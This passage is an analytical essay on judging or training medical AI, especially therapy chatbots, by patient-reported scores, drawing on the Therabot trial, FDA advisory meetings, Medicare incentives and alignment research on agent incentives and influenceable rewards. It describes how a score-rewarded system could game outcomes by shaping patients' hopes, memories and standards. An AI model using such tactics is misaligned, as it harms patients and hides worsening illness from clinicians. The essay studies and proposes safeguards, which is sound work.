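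In *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, Xi (2026) gives the trial the top evidence rating, "excellent". Random assignment justifies confidence that access to Therabot caused the difference in scores, but it cannot show which part of that access mattered. The exercises, the attention, or the hope of getting better may each have relieved depression. Disappointment at having to wait may also have affected the control group's answers, as it may have in the German trial of symptom monitoring.

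Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with human therapists. That bond may have made the therapy work better or made users reluctant to report that it had failed, and their own ratings cannot show which.

Jacobson told an FDA meeting that staff monitored every Therabot message in near real time and stepped in when a user seemed to be at risk. An app that offered the same conversations to a million people without those staff might be less safe.

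### What the FDA's advisers wanted from trials

The FDA's outside advisers on digital health met on November 6, 2025, and considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records their view that people on a waiting list may not be an ideal control group for such a product.

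According to the FDA staff briefing for the meeting, *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), companies typically compare a digital treatment with a sham version instead, because the placebo response is high in mental health trials. The sham should leave out only the part that is supposed to treat the illness and match the real product in everything else, including how long people use it and how pleasant it is to use.

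A trial could compare a therapy chatbot with a sham version that talks warmly about films and hobbies for the same number of hours. Patients might not realize which chatbot they had, so this could control for attention and hope better than a waiting list. But a friendly conversation may help a lonely person. If both groups improved, the trial might show that the therapy exercises added little without showing whether the chatbot was useful.

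Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list tests whether it is better than nothing, which matters to someone who cannot get an appointment. Caroline Pearson, whose institute evaluates digital health products, told the committee that digital tools help most when people have no other care. Her evidence covered digital tools in general, so it does not establish how well conversational AI works.

The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the advisers also wanted evidence beyond the PHQ-9, such as how well patients function and how often a chatbot misses an emergency. When one adviser asked whether the chatbots in earlier studies had given the PHQ-9 themselves, Pearson replied that practice varied. If the program that comforts a patient also asks how she feels, she may answer as she would to a kind therapist.

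The advisers wanted companies to keep monitoring a chatbot after release, because updates can change its behavior. They suggested tracking harm, changes in performance and signs of overuse. Time spent with a chatbot is hard to interpret, since a patient may use it every night because it is helping or because she has stopped calling her friends. Bradley Karlin, of a federal health research agency, said insurers worry about products that increase use without improving health. He also cited insurance data in which changes in depression severity tracked changes in the total cost of care, so costs offer a partial check that does not depend on what patients tell the chatbot.

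### What regulators have allowed since

As of November 2026, the FDA had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care, according to the GAO. The agency has cleared other software. In July, for example, it cleared Motivista, a prescription program for some symptoms of schizophrenia (Moen, 2026, *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*). Motivista does not hold open-ended conversations. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how it should evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI behind these chatbots.

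Some products may reach patients sooner through a pilot program called TEMPO. The FDA (2026) named the first participant, a maker of glucose monitors, in July and plans to choose up to about ten companies in each of four areas of medicine, one of which covers depression and anxiety. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports that two mental health companies, Limbic and SonderMind, have since joined. Participants can offer their products without the usual marketing authorization while they collect data on how patients do, so joining the pilot is not evidence that a product works.

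TEMPO is linked to ACCESS, a Medicare payment program that began in July 2026 and pays for results. Becker's Behavioral Health's *‘The economics just don’t work’* reports that the mental health results include the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and the patient's rating of how much she has changed. Under CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, Medicare pays up to $144 for a patient's first year and withholds half of it until the year ends. To earn the full amount, an organization needs at least half its patients to meet all their required targets, and its patients must not get too much substitute care elsewhere.

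CMS made some forms of gaming difficult. Patients who stop responding still count in the total. Many targets also depend on where a patient started, which reduces the incentive to turn away the sickest people.

The timing rules are looser. An organization can submit a patient's final mental health scores up to 180 days before the year ends, and a later relapse does not cancel the success. CMS collects later scores for monitoring and audits, but a program that asked about depression every week could wait until a patient had a good two weeks and submit that score, much as an English therapist could discharge a patient after a good week.

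### Judged by a score or trained on it

Testing a chatbot in a trial or tying payment to a target does not necessarily change what the chatbot says. Therabot's team trained it on conversations that experts wrote by hand, based on cognitive behavioral therapy. The team had first tried training models on online support forums and therapy transcripts, but these models gave unsafe or ineffective replies. Jacobson said that his team never trained the model on the trial's conversations, so the researchers used the PHQ-9 only to evaluate Therabot.

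Suppose a company instead trained a chatbot on the score, rewarding it for every point a patient's PHQ-9 fell over the next two weeks. All four routes to a better score would earn the same reward, so training would favor whatever the chatbot had said before the scores fell, whether it had taught patients to solve a problem or made them embarrassed to admit that they still had one.

Some cases fall in between. A company could test ten versions of a chatbot, keep the one with the best depression scores and repeat the process every month. The company would be selecting for lower PHQ-9 scores even though no single version was trained on them. ACCESS payments would give it a reason to do so. The FDA's staff also anticipated devices that monitor patients' responses and adjust their treatment accordingly.

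Through conversation, such a system can influence answers more directly than it could by choosing morphine doses. It can raise a patient's expectations by telling her that most people feel better by the third week. The PHQ-9 asks about the past two weeks, so the system can also influence what she remembers by asking her to describe her best afternoon just before the questionnaire appears. It can change her standards by suggesting that everyone feels tired and worthless sometimes, so that she no longer counts a bad evening as a symptom.

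Each of these remarks could be good care. Realistic hope can keep a patient in treatment, and remembering a pleasant afternoon can correct a belief that nothing ever goes well. But the remarks could also hide a worsening illness.

### The comparison with human therapists

Human therapists also raise hopes, revisit memories and question patients' standards. Much of cognitive behavioral therapy consists of changing how people appraise their lives. It would be odd to call this manipulation just because software does it.

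The objection is strongest for symptoms that consist partly of a judgment. The PHQ-9, for example, includes a question about how often patients have felt bad about themselves or felt that they were a failure. If a woman comes to believe that she has not failed her family, and feels relieved, that symptom has improved. There is no separate underlying condition that a better measure could detect. Sleep and appetite are different, because she can learn to mind a sleepless night less and still be exhausted the next day.

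Jacobson told the FDA's advisers that he expected patients to bond with a therapy chatbot, and thought a well-designed one should direct that bond toward treatment and not companionship. Thomas Maddox, one of the advisers, was less confident that design would be enough. He argued that reminding people they are talking to software does not stop them from trusting it too much, so regulators may need to limit what it can do.

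Human therapists can also flatter their patients, and those with recovery targets have a reason to welcome a low symptom score. But they also have professional duties and could lose their licenses, and they can choose to tell a patient something that will worsen that week's score. Developers can train a chatbot to do the same, provided its reward does not penalize it for the worse score.

The fairest comparison would judge both by the same evidence, including whether patients stay well after treatment ends and how their behavior changes. A woman who no longer believes she has failed her family may start returning their calls, but if she has only learned to choose a lower number on the questionnaire, she will probably go on avoiding them.

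## What a system learns about people when a reported score is its goal

A therapy chatbot has more ways than a morphine-dosing program to influence what patients report, but either can earn more when they report feeling better. An argument about what such systems learn runs as follows:

1. The system's reward depends on what patients report.
2. What they report depends on their expectations, memories, standards and relationships as well as on their bodies.
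3. The system has information about these psychological causes, or its actions affect them.
4. Improving the score therefore favors learning about these causes and using them.

A stronger version concludes that any such system must learn human psychology.

It is usually easy to check whether the reward depends on reports. Pain ratings made up a third of the morphine program's reward, and heart rate and breathing made up the rest. The argument does not apply to a chemistry program whose reward is how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, even if the company later asks patients whether the molecule eased their pain.

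The placebo, colonoscopy and knee studies leave little doubt that reports have psychological causes, but many of the effects are small. In the Cochrane review, placebos improved patient-reported outcomes by an average of 0.26 standard deviations. By the rule of thumb for drug trials, a program comparing two leaflets whose effects differed by that much would need about 240 patients per leaflet for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small clinic might never find the better leaflet, while an app with a million users could test hundreds of wordings at once, so the argument is more convincing for large systems.

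### Which causes a system can affect

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show how to check which things a system can influence to gain more reward. They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, including the system's decision and its reward. A system has an instrumental control incentive on something if influencing it is a means to more reward. They prove that this incentive can exist only if arrows lead from the decision to that thing, and from there to the reward.

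Software that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks may gain by changing people's opinions, because posts change opinions and opinions affect what people click on. Similarly, if a pain clinic's software writes the appointment reminders, the wording can affect a patient's hopes, which in turn affect her rating.

A path in the diagram shows only that the incentive is possible. If hopeful reminders don't change anyone's rating, the software has no incentive to send them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram also can't rank incentives by strength, so someone still has to measure how much the wording affects ratings.

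A system can predict an influence without having a reason to exert it. Everitt and colleagues say there is a response incentive when the best decision depends on a fact about the world, whether or not the system can change that fact. For example, software might offer anxious patients longer appointments because they have more questions. The software responds to their anxiety but doesn't necessarily gain by causing it.

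The same distinction applies to models that predict placebo response. Using one only to adjust a trial's results does not change patients' hopes, but clinic software that used one and also wrote the treatment descriptions could improve reported scores by raising those hopes.

A program that only proposes molecules seems the safest case. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which recommends building research systems that don't act in the world, suggests that networks specialized in one scientific domain may be enough for now. Such a network could learn a great deal of chemistry without learning anything about people.

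But if the company trained the program on trial results, the program could raise scores by raising patients' hopes. A molecule that makes the mouth tingle can reveal to patients that they are taking the real drug, which may improve their ratings. The program could exploit this psychology by proposing such molecules, without representing hope at all. It would only need to learn that certain chemical structures score well.

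### What a system has to learn

The claim that a system *must* learn about people has some mathematical support. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a system able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. The model consists of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

Their proof extracts the model from the system's choices between two incompatible goals. For example, a program that will reassure 100 patients might first have to commit to either more than *k* of them reporting less pain or at most *k* doing so. If it picks "more than *k*" for every value of *k* up to 59 and "at most *k*" from 60 onwards, it is acting as if reassurance works about 60% of the time, whether or not that figure appears in its code.

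The error in the extracted probability is at most:

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here p is the true probability, n is the number of steps in the longest goals the system can handle, and δ is the largest proportion by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. Handling longer goals requires a more accurate model. If p is 0.5 and δ is 10%, the estimate is within 0.11 of p for a system that handles 51 steps, and within 0.05 for one that handles 201.

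The theorem doesn't extend to systems that consider only the next outcome. Richens and colleagues show that even the best such system need not have learned the probabilities, since it only has to pick the better option. Piette's back-pain software looked only one choice ahead, so it didn't need a model of why a session worked.

The theorem's assumptions also don't hold for patients. It requires that the system observe the whole state of its environment, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities stay fixed. No program can observe a patient's hopes directly, death is irreversible, and people's standards change.

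*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) removes some of these restrictions. Its results cover systems that do well on average, even if not on every goal, and systems that see only part of what is going on. A system with only a partial view must remember enough to tell two histories apart if they lead to clearly different results on the tests it has to do well on. For example, if last month's disappointment strongly affects how a patient will rate the next treatment, a successful program must retain some information about it.

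A program needs to learn only the distinctions between people that its tasks test. Suppose two women will give the same pain ratings from now on, whatever the program does. One has less pain than before, and the other has as much as ever but doesn't want to complain. A program judged only by ratings doesn't need to tell them apart, but it might have to if its tasks also included predicting who will be able to climb stairs.

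This weakens the claim that the system must learn psychology but makes the underlying worry more serious. The system has to learn what changes the ratings, including some psychological causes if they matter enough, but it can do so without learning whether it is changing patients' experience or only their reports.

Nayebi shows that even a perfect model of how likely each action is to produce each result does not generally reveal what would have happened to the same person under a different action. If half of patients improve on a drug and half improve on reassurance alone, these could be the same patients or entirely different ones. The program could choose well between the two on average without being able to identify which patients needed the drug.

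A system that has to work in changing conditions needs to know more about causes. Suppose patients give better ratings on Mondays because an encouraging nurse works that day. A program that predicts ratings from the day of the week will do well until the nurse moves to Thursdays. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a system able to adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate model of what causes the outcome.

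The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as predicting a rating. Choosing a treatment is meant to affect the patient, so the result applies more to a placebo-response model that has to work in new hospitals than to dosing software.

The theorems therefore best support the strong claim for a system that manages many kinds of patients over long periods, and even there only by analogy. Experiments provide more direct evidence about a system that chooses words. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated approval learned to treat susceptible users differently without being instructed to look for them.

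The theorems also don't account for how much a chatbot has already learned about people from human writing before anyone rewards it for lowering a depression score. The reward may only have to determine which parts of that knowledge the chatbot uses.

### Taking expectation out of the score

Developers can remove some of the gain from raising patients' hopes by subtracting the improvement in a blinded placebo group when they calculate the reward. Suppose treatment A lowers pain by 1.5 points through its effect on the body and 0.2 through expectation, while treatment B lowers it by 0.3 and 2.0 points, respectively. Each has a placebo that looks and feels the same as the treatment.

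| Measure | Treatment A | Treatment B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fall in pain | 1.7 | 2.3 | B |
| Advantage over placebo, perfect blinding | 1.5 | 0.3 | A |
| Advantage if half the expectation effect leaks through | 1.6 | 1.3 | A |
| Advantage if 90% leaks through | 1.68 | 2.1 | B |

Perfect blinding cancels the expectation effect, but part of the effect remains if patients work out what they are taking. If the fraction that remains is *f*, A's advantage is 1.5 + 0.2*f* and B's is 0.3 + 2.0*f*. These are equal when *f* is two-thirds, and B's is larger above that.

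The leak can differ between treatments. If patients can't detect A but often recognize B by its side effects, B appears better than A once 60% of B's expectation effect leaks through. A system that could choose the dose would then gain by making B more noticeable. Raising B's leak from 50% to 90% adds 0.8 points to its apparent benefit, far more than its entire effect on the body.

The example assumes that the two effects add together, which is not true of every drug. It also leaves open whether the 2.0 points are relief that patients feel or only a change in their answers. If patients do feel it, those on B hurt less than those on A. A doctor might do best to prescribe A and find out what makes B so encouraging. If A could be made as encouraging without deceiving patients, pain would fall by up to 3.5 points.

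Most clinics have no placebo group, but Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a calculation that could serve a similar purpose. They call part of a system's environment "delicate" if its desired state is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A patient's hopes are a plausible example. Their method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action.

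They illustrate this with a robot fetching an ice cream. The long way round earns 1 point because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and an ordinary learner pushes them into a river to get past. The new objective calculates the robot's score as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the robot goes the long way. The equivalent for a pain app would be to score every message as if the patient's hopes were what they would be after a neutral message.

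A system can still influence people's preferences after its incentive to do so is removed. In the team's simulation of a content recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But preferences still changed, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations had some effect. A pain app with no incentive to lower patients' standards could still do so if it regularly advised them on what pain to put up with.

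The method is also hard to apply to patients. Farquhar and colleagues note that beliefs can be difficult to observe, and an app that asks patients how hopeful they are relies on another self-report. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the effect the method needs, so developers would have to use a simulation or make further assumptions.

Everitt and colleagues suggest the simpler change of rewarding their post recommender for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original interests. A pain app's reward could similarly be a fixed prediction of how patients would rate each treatment, so talking up its choice would not raise the reward. The prediction would have to be based on ratings collected under neutral conditions. If the ratings came from clinics that promoted treatment B enthusiastically, the app would still favor B.

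A medical version of the problem arises with HIV drugs, which can fail because they don't work well enough or because side effects make people stop taking them. *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways* (Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser, 2018) develops methods for choosing drugs by their chemical effect alone, as if patients took them as reliably as they would a reference treatment, and illustrates the methods with data from patients in Nigeria.

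A comparison that assumes equal adherence can leave out how many people take each drug properly. Suppose drug X controls the virus in 95% of people who take it properly, but only 60% do. Drug Y controls it in 85%, and 90% take it properly. If neither drug works in people who don't take it properly, X succeeds in 57% of patients and Y in about 77%. X looks better if we assume equal adherence. That comparison is useful to a chemist who hopes to make X easier to tolerate, but a doctor prescribing today should choose Y.

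### Whose standards should count

Subtracting a placebo group's scores does little to correct for a system that changes how patients judge their health. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways to define a good result when a person's preferences can change and the system can influence them. Each definition risks encouraging unwanted influence or making the system too cautious to be useful.

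If a footballer's rebuilt knee ligament fails, software could offer her a second operation or a course that teaches her to expect less of her knee.

- If the software judges each month by her standards at the time, it may gain by lowering them early and collecting better ratings afterwards.
- If it uses only her final standards, it has even more freedom, because her earlier objections don't count. The then-test has a similar weakness, since it judges the old knee by the new standard.
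- If it uses only her original standards, it may keep pushing her to return to football after she has happily taken up swimming.
- If it acts only when every set of standards she might come to hold favors acting, it can't secretly talk her into accepting a bad knee. It also can't recommend the operation if some possible future version of her would rather leave the knee alone.

Carroll and colleagues propose the last rule themselves and add a condition for choosing the best of the options it permits. They acknowledge that the rule may sometimes leave doing nothing as the only option. Their work does not show that all influence is bad, and they name therapy chatbots among the systems whose main value may lie in influencing people.

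Shortening a system's planning horizon is only a partial remedy. A system that looks one step ahead can't plan to lower a patient's expectations over six months, but it can still send a cheerful message an hour before the questionnaire. A longer horizon lets the system account for patients who feel misled and stop trusting it, but it also gives slow forms of influence time to raise the score.

### Building systems that know less about people

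A more radical response is to keep knowledge of people out of the system. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Garrabrant and Kumar (2019) argue for more research on advanced AI that doesn't model humans. They discuss systems far more powerful than a dosing program, but one of their arguments applies directly to reported scores. The better a system can predict what people will approve of, the less their approval reveals about whether its work is good.

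They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. A high mark may then reflect exam technique more than knowledge of the subject. If a program that knows only chemistry designs a painkiller and patients rate it highly, their ratings are a fairly independent check. They are a weaker check if the program has learned what makes patients give good ratings.

Patients' approval is not a fully independent check on a chemistry program, even if the program knows nothing about people. If developers keep revising the program until patients approve, they may select for drugs that only seem to work. Garrabrant and Kumar expect this selection pressure to be weaker than the pressure from training directly on approval. They also worry that a system that models people accurately is only a small change away from one that manipulates them.

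Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, disputed part of this in a conversation with Garrabrant that Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Shah argued that what a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, not on whether people supply the feedback. He thought a system could learn physics from human feedback without learning much about humans. Garrabrant replied that this becomes harder if people also judge how the system reasons, because their judgments carry information about them. Shah thought that giving up that kind of oversight could make systems less safe overall.

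Shah's distinction helps to sort medical systems. Designing a molecule is close to physics, so developers can leave most knowledge of people out of a system for that task with little loss. Talking to someone who is depressed is a task about people, and a chatbot with no knowledge of people would be useless or dangerous. Garrabrant and Kumar accept that many useful tasks are hard to specify without modeling people.

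Excluding psychology altogether would leave out people whose condition consists of what they experience, such as a depressed woman who believes she has failed her family. A rule against using patients' expectations would even forbid a nurse from reassuring someone that a twinge is harmless.

Restricting how a system changes people's minds makes more sense. If four in ten patients feel better by the third week, a chatbot may say so, but it may not say that most do. It should also tell patients when an exercise is meant to change how they think about their symptoms, and let them decline. Staff can check a chatbot's statements against the evidence without first deciding whether a better score reflects relief or politeness. Scores would improve less under this rule if exaggeration works better than the truth, though results with open-label placebos suggest that honesty need not remove the whole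 effect.

### Comparing the safeguards

Any hospital or company that uses reported scores as a target can also use several other safeguards. Each blocks some ways of improving the score more than others.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the system choose only doses or session types | Changing reports through wording or timing | Noticeable drug effects, and patients who stop answering | Loses reassurance and teaching that could help |
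| Reward a physical measurement instead | Changing only the experience or the report | Changes in effort or in the timing of the test | Ignores suffering that the test can't detect |
| Have outsiders collect reports on a fixed schedule | Pleasing staff, picking good moments and surveying only the healthiest | Sincere changes in hopes, memories and standards | Staff time, and more questions for people who are ill |
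| Block actions that exceed a safety limit | Harm from pursuing the score too far | All four routes, within the limit | Too little treatment if the limit is badly set |
| Measure function as well as symptoms | Lower ratings that come with a less active life | Exaggerated activity and overexertion | Penalizes people who can't become more active |

Physical measurements are the most tempting substitute for reported scores because patients can't change them to be polite. They work best when they measure the danger itself, as breathing rate does for a patient on morphine, and badly when they are used as a proxy for wellbeing. Other objective numbers can fail in the same way, as the opioid dose limits did.

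Outside collectors can also deal with missing answers if they decide in advance how to count them. If the clinic counted each evening that the woman with the broken wrist skipped as a 10, her average would be 7.4 instead of 4. That is slightly above her true average of 7, but the clinic would no longer gain when she didn't answer. It would instead have a reason to pester her for answers, so someone should limit the number of calls.

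How a system combines symptom and function scores matters as much as whether it measures both. Suppose a drug lowers a patient's pain by three points but makes her activity score two points worse. A reward based on the average change would credit the drug with half a point. A reward based on the worse of the two changes would deduct two points. The stricter rule suits someone with chronic back pain who hopes to go back to work. It would serve a dying patient badly, since she may gladly accept sleeping more if it eases the pain.

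A company can also keep one measure out of the reward and use it as a check. Suppose the PHQ-9 scores of a chatbot's users fall by an average of six points when they answer in the app, but by three when independent interviewers give the same questionnaire to a random 200 of them. Something about answering in the app may account for the difference, and the company should look for it before claiming a six-point benefit. The check will lose its value if the company trains the chatbot on the interviews. Even discarding every version that does badly in them would gradually favor chatbots whose users do well in interviews, so the company would need to change the questions or interviewers from time to time.
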